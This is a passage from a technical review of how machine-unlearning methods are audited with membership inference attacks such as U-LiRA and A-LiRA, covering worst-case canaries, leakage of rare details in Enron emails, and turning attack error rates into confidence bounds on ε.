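The comparison has a problem, however, because the models that stood in for retrained ones had trained on LIMA alone, without any planted examples. When the forget set was the private information, the retain set still contained the other 200 planted examples (the random strings and false answers), so even a perfectly retrained model would have differed from the stand-ins. The stand-ins also had not gone through any unlearning, so side effects of the procedure could have helped the attacker.

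It is unclear how much of the 80% these differences explain. They do not seem to explain all of it, at least for the random strings. U-LiRA's accuracy on those strings dropped sharply at one point during unlearning, although the other 200 planted examples had been in the model's training data throughout.

Fine-tuning on 1,300 examples takes little enough compute to repeat 20 times, but pre-training does not, so applying LiRA to a model's pre-training data takes much more compute.

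### Too little, then too much

That drop came after the second epoch of unlearning, when the unlearned models' losses on the random strings overlapped heavily with those of models that had never seen the strings. By the third epoch the two groups had begun to separate again, this time because the unlearned models' losses had become higher, and accuracy eventually returned to its level before unlearning.

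Losses on the private information changed more slowly, so no single stopping point would have suited both kinds of text. After ten epochs, these losses were still approaching those of the comparison models, and U-LiRA was right nearly 80% of the time.

Kurmanji and colleagues had seen over-unlearning in image classifiers and proposed a way to limit it. SCRUB saves a copy of the model after every epoch. When unlearning ends, the developer measures the model's error on held-out images of the same kind as the forget set, then goes back to the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. This needs no retrained model. In one experiment with 100 images to forget, their population attack was right 65% of the time on the original model and 78% after SCRUB without this correction, so unlearning had made the images easier to identify. Going back to an earlier copy reduced the figure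 to 59%, compared with 54% for a retrained model.

The correction matches an average over the forget set, while U-LiRA tests each example separately. If the loss is 0.3 too low on half of the forgotten letters and 0.3 too high on the other half, the average is right but every letter is still detectable.

Hayes and colleagues therefore tried to build an unlearning method that would resist U-LiRA. They measured the average log probability of each random string in models that had never trained on it. During gradient ascent, they left a string out of the next batch once its log probability had fallen to that level. They stopped when more than half of the strings had been left out. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

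Many strings kept losing probability after they left the batch. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to give any random string a high loss, so unlearning one string affected the others. Their method would have been impractical anyway, because a developer who already has models that never trained on the data does not need to unlearn it.

### Harm to the people who stayed

Fu and colleagues' attack on retained data needed both the original and the unlearned model, but the unlearned model alone can also expose that data. Before and after unlearning, Hayes and colleagues used U-LiRA to estimate the probability that each retained image had been in the training set. This probability rose for more than half of the retained images after SCRUB or SPARSITY, and for nearly 70% after a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

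A likely reason is that all three methods train further on the retain set, which gives the model more chances to memorise it. Hayes and colleagues suggest doing this training with differential privacy.

Starting from a model trained with differential privacy may not be enough by itself. In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) applied three unlearning methods to image classifiers trained with ε = 2. Every forgotten image became harder to identify, but all three methods pushed some retained images over the limit set by ε. The number of such images is uncertain because Gu and colleagues used each image's highest ratio of TPR to FPR, estimated from 500 models, and chance alone will make some of these maxima too high.

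### Cheaper estimates

The main obstacle to using these tests is the computing time needed to train shadow models. Carlini and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, so 256 of them took about a day. Pawelczyk and colleagues used only ten shadow models, but their main experiments on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters still needed roughly 1,800 hours of GPU time.

Carlini and colleagues themselves proposed one way to reduce the computation. Their offline attack trains only models that never saw the example, so the training can be done before anyone asks about that example. It flags a target model whose confidence in the example is unusually high compared with those models' confidence. On CIFAR-10, it had a TPR of 7.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 8.4% for the full version. The offline attack looks only for confidence that is too high, which is a serious gap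 for unlearning. Unless the tester makes it two-sided, it would pass an over-unlearned record with a loss of 9.

Gu and colleagues' method, A-LiRA, trains only one model with the example and one without it. To get a distribution of scores from each model, they make 100 altered copies of the image by flipping, rotating and shifting it, then fit a normal curve to their scores. On CIFAR-10, A-LiRA took 0.53 GPU-hours per image, compared with 4.76 for LiRA. Its AUC was 0.703, against 0.706 for LiRA, and its TPR at an FPR of 1% was slightly higher.

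The shortcut uses the spread in loss over altered copies on one model to estimate the spread over retrained models on one image, but these are different quantities. Suppose retrained models have losses between 2.6 and 3.4 on a record, and the tester's single model has a loss of 2.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 over altered copies. Another retrained model with a loss of 3.0 would then look four standard deviations away, although 3.0 is in the middle of the range for retrained models.

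A-LiRA also compares the highest of the 100 scores with curves fitted to all of them. The highest of 100 normally distributed values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the result isn't a true likelihood ratio, and the tester needs other models to find a suitable threshold. Gu and colleagues trained 30 models for this, in addition to the 500 they used to estimate error rates for individual images.

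A-LiRA trains a model on the example but never runs the unlearning algorithm on that model. It therefore reduces the compute needed for LiRA, but not for U-LiRA. It can detect an example that still looks like training data, but it has no curve for one that looks over-unlearned. Using A-LiRA on text would also require altered copies that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases, and paraphrasing a text can change the loss much more than flipping an image does.

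*SMI* does away with shadow models entirely. It takes the features that the unlearned model computes for three groups of images: retained, unseen and forgotten. It then assumes that the features of the forgotten group are a mixture,

forgotten = (1 − ρ) × retained + ρ × unseen,

and finds the proportion ρ that fits best. A ρ of 1 means that the forgotten images look just like unseen ones. The more accurate of its two versions takes about four seconds, while training one shadow model takes 41 minutes.

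On retrained models, where ρ should be 1, this version gave values between 0.90 and 0.94. LiRA-type attacks classified a smaller share of the same images as unseen, which *SMI* treats as a sign that its own estimate is better. But the comparison included only retrained models, so a test that rated every model as fully unlearned would have scored best. The results for approximate methods are more informative. *SMI* gave SCRUB values between 0.62 and 0.78, clearly below those for the retrained models, although the correct values are unknown.

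The mixture assumption also fails for over-unlearning. If retained letters have losses around 1, unseen letters around 3 and forgotten letters around 9, no mixture of the first two groups resembles the third, and the fitted ρ has no clear meaning. ρ also describes a whole group (the estimates stabilized at about 200 images), so it cannot be used to determine whether one patient's record is still detectable. U-LiRA can be run on a single chosen record, and a later variant, U-LiRA+, focuses on examples that are especially hard to forget.

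## Typical texts and the texts hardest to forget

U-LiRA tests each text separately, so the result of an audit depends on which texts the tester chooses. In an invented example, a hospital deletes 1,000 letters. On 990 of them, an adversary who accepts an FPR of 1% has a TPR of 1%, no better than guessing. The other ten letters are unusual, and on those the TPR is 90%. The average TPR is 1.9%, which suggests a nearly perfect deletion, although the adversary can probably recognise most of the ten unusual letters. A tester who checks 20 letters at random has an 82% chance of missing all ten.

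An average-case audit draws its forget set at random from the training data and measures how well the unlearning method does overall. A worst-case audit searches for the texts on which the method does worst. Let a(x) be the adversary's advantage, TPR − FPR, on text x. The average-case audit estimates the mean of a(x), and the worst-case audit estimates its maximum. Nobody can try every text, so a worst-case audit gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

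Testers often write texts that they expect to be hard to forget and plant them in the training data. Researchers call these planted texts canaries. For example, Hayes and colleagues added random strings and private details to PaLM 2's fine-tuning data as canaries.

### Why some texts leave more of a trace

A very simple model, which only counts, shows why texts differ. Imagine a classifier that sorts letters into "urgent" and "routine" by a single phrase. It counts how many training letters with that phrase had each label, and adds one to both counts so that no probability is ever zero. The hospital wants to delete a letter labelled "urgent". How much that letter changed the loss on itself depends on what the retain set contains:

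| Retain letters with the same phrase | Loss if never trained on the letter | Loss if trained on it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all "urgent" | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.0001 |
| none | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 100, all "routine" | 4.62 | 3.94 | 0.68 |

In the first row, the model could learn nothing from this letter that it hadn't already learned from the others. A difference of 0.0001 would disappear in the variation between training runs. In the last row, the deleted letter contradicts the retain set, so if a model gives "urgent" even a little extra probability, it must have got that from the deleted letter. A neural network goes over its data several times and can memorise the exception, which makes the difference even larger.

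An adversary's ability to detect a deletion is a poor guide to how much of the text's influence the method removed. Suppose the standard deviation of the loss between models is 0.2 in both of the following examples. A consent form has a loss of 1.00 on retrained models and 0.99 on the original model. A method that does nothing leaves the loss at 0.99 and removes none of the form's influence, but no adversary could tell the result from a retrained model. An odd letter has a loss of 6 on retrained models and 1 on the original. A method that raises the loss to 4 has undone 60% of the effect, but the remaining gap is ten standard deviations, so detection is certain. An audit should therefore measure privacy (whether anyone can detect the deletion) separately from efficacy (how close the model is to a retrained one), because an audit that measures only privacy, on texts like the consent form,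 will pass a method that does nothing.

### False memory and mislabelled texts

Du and colleagues argue that existing audits of language models are flawed because of what they call "false memory". A model generalises from its training data, and texts from one source overlap heavily, so the original model behaves as if it had also trained on similar texts that it never saw. An adversary in the forgotten-or-unseen game therefore has trouble separating the two groups even before any unlearning, and its failure to do so afterwards is little evidence that the unlearning method worked.

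To fix this, they audit with texts about which a model has "zero memory" unless it trained on them. They use mislabelled examples, which *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* had found to be the most vulnerable kind in image classification. For example, the film review "I love this movie so much!" might be labelled "negative", a label no model would learn from other reviews.

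Their method, U-LiRA+, applies U-LiRA to such texts. The tester gives wrong labels to a sample of texts and adds a random half of them to the training data. After training, the tester unlearns that half and runs U-LiRA on the whole sample.

Du and colleagues ran the audit on two language models, OPT-1.3b and Pythia-1.4b. They fine-tuned the models to predict whether the writer of a comment was young or old in one dataset, and whether the writer had a low or high income in the other. Agents based on GPT-4 wrote the comments after both models were released, so the comments could not have been in either model's general training data. The forget set was 1% of the data.

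They tested gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, a KL method and a task-vector method. The KL method pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from those of the original model. The task-vector method subtracts from the weights the change that further training on the forget set would cause. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% on the income task, with ordinary U-LiRA on correctly labelled comments for comparison.

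| Unlearning method | OPT, U-LiRA+ | OPT, U-LiRA | Pythia, U-LiRA+ | Pythia, U-LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.8% | 12.3% | 79.2% | 14.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.1% | 8.3% | 57.8% | 14.3% |
| KL | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Negative preference optimization | 61.8% | 8.8% | 77.2% | 13.7% |
| Task vector | 72.1% | 10.5% | 68.4% | 14.3% |
| Retraining | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

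The first row supports the argument about false memory. On original models, which had certainly trained on the texts, U-LiRA recognised only about one in eight ordinary comments, compared with more than three quarters of the mislabelled ones. An auditor using U-LiRA could therefore miss an incomplete deletion. For the KL method on OPT, U-LiRA's result of 0.3% makes the deletion look almost perfect, but U-LiRA+ still finds 41.6% of the mislabelled texts.

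Du and colleagues' best-known finding is that an adversary could still identify over 70% of unlearned texts with an error rate below 0.1%. They describe this as the worst case. Only two of the eight combinations of model and approximate method exceeded 70%: the task vector on OPT and negative preference optimization on Pythia. The other six ranged from zero to 68.4%. No method did well on both models. Gradient ascent was the best on OPT but left 57.8% of texts identifiable on Pythia, while the KL method was the best on Pythia but did poorly on OPT. Even a rate of zero does not prove forgetting, because the forgotten-or-unseen game does not detect damage that affects all texts equally.

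The 0.1% false positive rate is imprecise. All the rates for this task are multiples of 1/351, which suggests that there were 351 forgotten texts. If there were about as many unseen texts, a single false positive would give a rate of 0.28%, so "0.1%" means that there were none. The true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.85%, but the conclusion that many of the mislabelled texts remained detectable would still hold.

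Du and colleagues also attacked models by comparing them before and after unlearning. Even an attacker who saw only the loss could identify several of the deleted texts with one mistake. In some tests, retraining exposed more texts than the approximate methods did. An attacker with both sets of weights could reconstruct about two thirds to four fifths of the words in a deleted text on Pythia, and less than half on OPT.

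### From wrong labels to ordinary documents

A hospital letter differs from a mislabelled comment in ways that matter for the test. The classifier in these experiments chooses between two answers, and a wrong label puts the whole training signal into that choice. A letter has hundreds of tokens, most of them predictable, and a model that generates text has no label to flip. Du and colleagues chose classification partly because researchers had hardly explored which texts would make an equally hard test for text generation.

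The result for a letter would depend on which tokens the tester measures. Suppose a letter has 300 tokens, including a ten-digit telephone number with one token per digit. A model that never saw the letter has a loss of 2.3 on each digit, and one that memorised the number has a loss of 0.3. Their losses differ by 2 on the digits but by only 0.07 when averaged over the whole letter, which is easy to miss if retraining runs vary by 0.2. An audit of average losses could therefore pass a model that still retains the telephone number, the one part of the letter the patient cares about.

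Experiments on generated text suggest the same but do not give a comparable figure. Hayes and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 80% for PaLM 2, but they used only ten target models of each kind, too few to measure the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. In their *FUMA* experiments, Deepak and colleagues tested 258 models and used no contradictory labels, but only attackers with the weights did much better than guessing.

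Du and colleagues' own comparison is perhaps the best evidence on ordinary texts. After unlearning with three of the four approximate methods, U-LiRA still identified between 8% and 14% of correctly labelled comments at an FPR of 0.1%, where guessing would identify 0.1%. So some ordinary texts also stayed detectable, but far fewer than 70%. The comparison used classification tasks, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages for letters.

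### Rare details in real emails

Mislabelled texts are an extreme case. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a milder one in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, using texts that are ordinary except for a rare personal detail. They use "minority" to mean any group of texts that share a feature uncommon in the training data, whether or not that feature is demographic.

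The main source was a collection of 535,703 emails from 158 employees of Enron, an American energy company. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in it, while 484, the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. An auditor who deletes a random 1% of these emails has a 1% chance of including the one with the Allentown number.

Wei and colleagues compared three forget sets of equal size. The first was a random sample of emails with telephone numbers. The second contained the same emails with every area code changed to 484, so any difference between the first two results must come from the area code. The third contained real emails with the rarest area codes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 texts and Llama 2 7B on 50,000, and removed 1% of the texts each time.

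To measure what was left, they used a score from the MUSE benchmark, here in the form

leakage = (AUC on the unlearned model − AUC on the retrained model) / AUC on the retrained model,

where each AUC describes how well an attack separates the forget set from texts the model never trained on. If the AUC is 0.50 after retraining and 0.55 after unlearning, the leakage is 0.10. A positive score means that the model has forgotten too little, and a negative score that it has overshot. These are some of the results for an attack based on the loss:

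| Model and method | Random emails | Code changed to 484 | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| GPT-2, SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| GPT-2, gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Llama 2, no unlearning | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Llama 2, SCRUB | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| Llama 2, gradient ascent | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that leakage is at least 20% higher for minorities in most cases. For the telephone numbers, the gap is at least that large in 68 of 84 comparisons across seven unlearning methods, three attacks and both models. They find a similar pattern for rare email domains and the year of judgment in a set of court cases.

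On GPT-2, the rare details seem to leak more mainly because the original model had memorised them more strongly. SCRUB left 88% of the original leakage for random emails and 89% for those with the changed code, and gradient ascent left 47% and 49%. Each removed about the same share from both groups, but the emails with the changed code had leaked more to begin with. By contrast, a method that retrains only the last layers left 14% of the leakage for random emails and 28% for the changed ones.

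Gradient ascent on Llama 2 reversed the pattern. It overshot, and the random emails ended up further from the retrained model than the rare ones. So a text that is hard to forget under one method may be less exposed than an ordinary text under another. It therefore makes sense to test several kinds of forget set and report the worst result, as Wei and colleagues recommend.

The experiment gives only limited evidence about one person's request, for two reasons. Changing every code to 484 put about a hundred emails with that code into GPT-2's training data, and the unlearning step removed them all at once, so the result might differ for a single Allentown number. The three attacks were also population attacks, which probably missed traces that a per-example attack would have found.

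### Whose deletion the audit should protect

Wei and colleagues hold that the right to be forgotten belongs to every person equally, and on that view an average is the wrong measure. If deletion works for 99% of a hospital's patients, it has still failed a patient whose record remains recognisable. Deletion requests are also unlikely to come from a random sample of patients. A patient with a rare disease may have more reason than most to ask for deletion, and her record is more likely to be one that the model memorised.

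A developer could object that real people's records don't resemble film reviews with the wrong label. Testers can keep inventing stranger texts, and a high detection rate on those doesn't show how often real deletions fail. Guarding against failures on such texts may also make the model worse for everyone. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the best balance between privacy and quality came from Langevin unlearning, which adds random noise to the updates during both the original training and the unlearning. A developer who wanted to use it would have to add noise from the start of training, before any patient had asked for a deletion.

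The reply is right about rates, since the 77% for mislabelled comments on Pythia depends on texts chosen to be hard and so doesn't estimate how many patients remain exposed. But there is still a case for worst-case audits. Du and colleagues point out that human error puts mislabelled examples in real datasets, and a patient whose record contains a wrong diagnosis has good reason to want it deleted. The emails with rare area codes were also real. Without unlearning, their leakage on GPT-2 was 79% higher than that of random emails, and after SCRUB it was 92% higher.

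A hospital can partly avoid the question of which invented texts are realistic, because it has the real records that patients have asked it to delete. It could train a few models without those records and rank the records by how much the loss on each rises compared with the original model. The records with the largest rises are the most likely to stay recognisable if unlearning does too little, so the hospital could use most of its shadow models to test them. It should also test some of the other records, since gradient ascent on Llama 2 left ordinary emails further from the retrained model than rare ones.

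## Turning error rates into a measured bound

Once the hospital has chosen which records to test, it can train models of both kinds, attack them and count the attack's mistakes. The counts depend on the attack and its cut-off, so they have to be converted into a value of ε before a regulator can compare them with the developer's guarantee.

### What an attack can refute

(ε,δ)-unlearning limits the error rates of every possible test. Solving the two limits for ε gives

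ε ≥ log[(TPR − δ) / FPR] and ε ≥ log[(1 − FPR − δ) / FNR].

An auditor takes the larger of the two values, or zero if both are negative. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses the same formulas to audit differential privacy. Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 with δ = 0, and an attack has an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 40%. The first formula gives log 8, or about 2.1, so the claim is false. The auditor doesn't have to show that the attack is good, because the claim covers every attack.

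With an FPR of 30% instead, the bound is only 0.29. This is consistent with the claim but does not prove it, because a better attack could raise the bound.

Even a guarantee with a mathematical proof is worth trying to refute, because the proof or the code may contain a mistake. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an audit in which the measured lower bound exceeded the supposedly proved limit.

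Low bounds are harder to interpret. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) changed differentially private training to filter out unusual examples. Auditors usually plant unusual examples, so the bounds they could measure fell, sometimes to about zero, while the proved upper limit on ε stayed the same. Either the filtered training protects people better than the proof shows, or nobody has yet found an attack that gets past the filter. Modi and colleagues accept both possibilities and warn against reading a low bound as a security guarantee.

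### Confidence limits by hand

An auditor has to estimate an attack's true error rates from its mistakes on a limited number of models. *Debugging Differential Privacy* shows how misleading these estimates can be. If an attack correctly flags a single unlearned model and no retrained ones, the observed FPR is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε, even though two more trials could bring the bound down to zero.

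Auditors therefore replace each observed error rate with an upper confidence limit, usually the Clopper-Pearson limit. For k errors in n trials, this limit is the rate p at which k or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence, as does the bound on ε computed from them.

If the attack made no errors, the calculation is short. The chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.025 gives

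p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

If an attack correctly classifies all five models of each kind, either error rate could still be as high as 52.2%, because 0.025^(1/5) is 0.478. At δ = 0, the bound on ε is log(0.478 / 0.522), which is negative and so counts as zero, meaning the result provides no information about ε. With 1,000 models of each kind and no errors, the limit on each rate is 0.37%, and the bound is log(0.9963 / 0.0037), or about 5.6.

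| Models of each kind, no errors | Upper limit on each error rate | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 0 |
| 6 | 46% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 31% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 7.9 |

Using ten times as many models raises the bound by only about 2.3. An auditor with a flawless attack would need about 81,000 models of each kind to refute a claim of ε = 10.

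The limits are also somewhat too cautious. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that Clopper-Pearson intervals usually contain the true rate more often than their stated confidence level requires. It adds that auditors who compute two-sided intervals waste half of their permitted error on lower limits that the bound on ε rarely uses.

Real attacks make mistakes, so the best cut-off depends on how many models the auditor has. The table shows this for the earlier example with mean losses of 3.0 and 3.3. The last two columns assume the observed counts match the true rates as closely as whole numbers allow.

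| Cut-off on the loss | FPR | Bound from the true rates | Bound with 100 models of each kind | Bound with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | 22.7% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 3.47 | 1% | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 3.62 | 0.1% | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The strictest cut-off would be the best of the three if the auditor knew the true rates, but with 100 models it gives no bound.

### Choosing the cut-off afterwards

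Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) show in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that the stated confidence no longer holds when an auditor tries every cut-off and reports the highest bound. Each bound has a small chance of being wrong, and the highest of many tends to be one that chance has raised. When they recomputed earlier audits of differential privacy, the uncorrected bounds exceeded the proved limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower. A regulator who relied on an uncorrected bound could wrongly accuse a developer of breaking a promise.

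The simplest remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of models and count the errors on another. Alternatively, the auditor can fix a list of cut-offs in advance and divide the permitted 2.5% among them (a Bonferroni correction). With 100 cut-offs and no errors on 1,000 models of each kind, the correction lowers the bound from 5.6 to 4.8. Dorseuil and colleagues also consider an inequality that covers all cut-offs at once by adding the same margin to every observed rate. With 1,000 models the margin is 4.3 percentage points, more than four times an FPR of 1%.

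These corrections can greatly weaken the bound. In Modi and colleagues' experiments, the Bonferroni correction often made it negligible, while using separate models kept it meaningful but often made it 3 to 10 times looser.

An auditor can get a tighter bound from a few models by assuming that the ROC curve is the one for two normal distributions with equal spreads. A single point on the curve then fixes the distance between the means, from which the auditor can calculate ε for any δ. Dorseuil and colleagues prefer this approach for this reason, but Modi and colleagues point out that it is only a heuristic unless the true curve has that shape. The assumption can fail because an unlearning method that leaves the mean loss unchanged but doubles its spread has a differently shaped curve.

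### An ε for every photograph

The first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, held in 2023, brought this kind of scoring to unlearning. The 1,121 teams started with a model that sorted face images into ten age groups and had to make it forget roughly 2% of its training images. Each person's photographs were either all in the forget set or all in the retain set.

Triantafillou and colleagues ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For each photograph in the forget set, they computed the logit of the probability that each model gave to the correct age group. They then tried many attacks on these scores. A one-cut-off attack assigns every score above the cut-off to whichever kind of model has the higher median. A two-cut-off attack assigns every score between the cut-offs to the kind with the sharper peak. For each attack they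 calculated

ε̂ = max{log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR]},

and the photograph received the highest value that any attack achieved.

The formula uses the observed error rates without confidence limits, so ε̂ is an estimate and not a lower bound. The estimate and the bound differ most when an attack makes no errors. In that case the organisers set ε̂ to infinity, whereas Clopper-Pearson limits would give a bound of 4.9 for 512 models of each kind. If only one error rate was zero, they discarded the attack because they assumed the zero came from having too few models.

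To score a method, they converted each photograph's ε̂ into points, which halve with every further 0.5. A photograph with an ε̂ of 0.2 earns full points, one with 0.7 earns half, and one with 3.2 earns a sixty-fourth. The average over the forget set is the forgetting quality, F, and

final score = F × (retain accuracy, unlearned / retrained) × (test accuracy, unlearned / retrained).

The accuracy ratios penalise a method that forgets by damaging the model. As with any average-case audit, a method can score well despite failing completely on a few photographs. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the highest ε̂ instead, but many methods were similarly bad in the worst case, which made them hard to tell apart. Some photographs had an ε̂ close to the highest measurable value, about 6, under all twelve methods they examined.

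After the competition they compared seven leading entries with existing methods, this time with 1,024 models of each kind and fresh models for each repetition. Several entries beat SCRUB and the other existing methods. The entry with the best forgetting quality reset 99% of the network's weights, choosing those closest to zero, and then trained on the retain set. It also lost the most points for reduced accuracy. The entrants had an advantage because they had developed their methods to do well on this score. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, only some of the entries kept their lead after light tuning.

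The ranking barely changed under most versions of the evaluation that needed less compute. The exception was the version that needed the least, which the competition itself had used. It derived all 512 unlearned models from a single original model, and it underrated one of the leading entries. Choosing cut-offs and counting errors on the same models made forgetting look slightly worse than it was but did not change the ranking. The score is therefore more reliable for ranking methods than for estimating ε. Earlier work most often used the gap in forget-set accuracy between unlearned and retrained models. That gap was a poor substitute for the score, because methods with similar gaps had very different scores.

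Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that training so many models is worthwhile only if a method that does well on one forget set can be expected to do well on others.

### Guessing which data the model forgot

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built their July 2026 auditor to test claimed values of ε directly. Their adversary knows the training and unlearning algorithms, the model's initial weights and the shuffled order of the training data. It can query the unlearned model but does not know the remaining randomness, such as any noise the method added. The guarantees of the certified methods they tested still hold against this adversary because they depend on that noise.

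The audit starts with m candidate batches. In each run, the auditor picks half of them at random, trains a model on that half together with the retain set, and then unlearns the chosen batches. The model never trains on the other half. Using only the unlearned model, the auditor labels r/2 batches "forgotten" and r/2 "never trained on", and abstains on the rest. Random guessing would get half of the r labels right on average, so any reliable excess is evidence that the model retains a trace of the forgotten batches. The auditor bases its guesses on LiRA-style normal curves fitted to the scores from 50 separate calibration runs.

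Abstaining on batches it is unsure about helps the auditor avoid mistakes that would lower the bound. But if it abstains too often, it makes so few guesses that even a perfect result supports only a modest bound.

The guesses compare two unlearned models with different forget sets, whereas the definition compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. If each unlearned model is within a factor e^ε of the retrained model, two unlearned models can differ by a factor of up to e^ε × e^ε, or e^(2ε). The audit therefore measures a bound on 2ε, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues halve to get a bound on ε.

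The main audit assumes δ = 0. The formula for a positive δ multiplies δ by the number of possible sets of guesses, which is about e^4475 in the largest experiments, so even a δ of one in ten billion would make the result meaningless.

These are the 95% confidence bounds for three methods that have no valid guarantee on neural networks. The photographs come from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the forget pool was chosen at random.

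| Method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based unlearning | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Forget-set ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.17 |

The Hessian method uses the second derivatives of the loss to estimate how the weights would change without the forget set, and then adds noise. Its guarantee requires a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, which a neural network doesn't have. On CIFAR-100 its bound was the highest of all the methods. Adding ten times as much noise lowered the bound to 0.20, but accuracy on new images fell from 51% to 19%.

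The Shakespeare model predicts the next character of text and has 825,220 weights, far fewer than a modern language model. The forget pool contained the lines of 33 speaking roles, cut into 400 pieces. Forget-set ascent left almost no measurable trace on the Shakespeare task but a large one on CIFAR-100, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

### Reading a bound of 142.5

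The ε of 142.5 covers the whole forget set, and small traces in thousands of images add up, so a factor of e^142.5 does not mean that anyone could recognise individual forgotten images with near certainty. By the formula for the audit, a bound of 142.5 requires about 71% of the 3,000 guesses in each run to be right. The bound of 16.06 on Shakespeare requires about 88 correct guesses out of 100, and 0.17 requires about 56. These values are not comparable with the competition's, which describe one photograph at a time.

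The 0.17 may also miss over-unlearning that affects forgotten and unseen pieces equally, which is possible here because both come from the same roles.

Refuting ε at δ = 0 does not refute the same ε with a positive δ. In the example with means of 3.0 and 3.3, the hospital could truthfully claim ε = 3 with δ = 0.05. The cut-off of 3.62 has a TPR of 5.6% and an FPR of 0.1%, so ε must be at least 4 if δ = 0. Subtracting the δ of 0.05 from the TPR first lowers the bound to about 1.8, which is consistent with the claim. The 142.5 likewise refutes only claims with δ = 0. It would still be hard to reconcile with a small ε and a tiny δ, because a tiny δ allows only for rare events, and the auditor guessed well on average over ten runs.

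### When the bound is zero

The certified methods all had very low measured bounds. One of them, model clipping, repeatedly limits the size of the weights and adds noise before fine-tuning on the retain set. Its measured bound was zero at claimed ε values of 1, 10 and 100,000. A guarantee with ε = 100,000 offers no practical protection, so either the method unlearns far better than its guarantee requires or the audit was too weak to detect the data's remaining influence.

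The audit was certainly too weak to refute the larger claims. For model clipping it used only six batches of 750 images, and there are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six. If any two unlearned models are within a factor e^ε′ of each other, the chance of guessing all six batches correctly is at most

e^ε′ / (e^ε′ + 19).

Suppose the auditor had guessed everything correctly in all 100 runs. For that to have at least a 5% chance of happening, the chance of guessing everything correctly in a single run must be at least 97%, which makes ε′ about 6.4. Halving this gives a bound of 3.2, so a perfect attack could have refuted the claim of 1, but not those of 10 or 100,000. Even if each image were its own batch, the forget pool of 4,500 images would limit the bound from this audit to about 1,560.

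The audit of the uncertified methods instead used 4,500 batches of one image each, for which the highest possible bound was above 1,000. Sarmasarkar and colleagues showed how much batch size matters by testing forget-set ascent alone and changing only the size of the batches. The table gives the highest bound over several numbers of guesses.

| Images per batch | Batches | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|
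| 1 | 4,500 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 450 | 65.2 |
| 100 | 45 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 9 | 1.3 |

A method that leaves a strong trace also gets a bound close to zero when the audit uses batches nearly as large as those used for model clipping. Part of the difference between certified and uncertified methods therefore comes from the audit settings. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used such large batches because noise hides the effect of a small batch, and an auditor who must choose among a huge number of combinations then does no better than chance.

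The other certified method, rewind-to-delete, goes back to a saved copy of the model, trains it on the retain set and adds noise. Its guarantee holds only if every training step uses the full dataset, and a CIFAR-100 model trained this way was only about 4% accurate, so it had learned little that unlearning could remove.

To find out how much of the gap is slack, Sarmasarkar and colleagues studied convex problems, where they could attack the weights directly. They compared the unlearned model with the model the same procedure produces when given nothing to delete, so they did not need to halve the bound and could use the same δ as the guarantee. They tested two unlearning methods: output perturbation, which limits the size of the weights and adds noise, and perturbed Newton, which corrects the weights using second derivatives before adding noise.

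| Claimed ε | Measured, output perturbation | Measured, perturbed Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| 800 | not tested | 10.2 |

The bounds stop at 10.2 because that is about the most that 200,000 test cases can show. (The test cases were draws from normal distributions fitted to 50 models of each kind, so the confidence limits ignore any error in the fit.)

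Some of the remaining gap exists because the guarantees are loose. Perturbed Newton adds enough noise to hide the largest difference in weights that its proof allows, but in the most favourable setup Sarmasarkar and colleagues could find, the actual difference was 22% of that maximum. For a logistic loss it was 0.003%, and the audit returned zero. Output perturbation's proof allows a difference closer to the actual one, so its measured bounds are higher.

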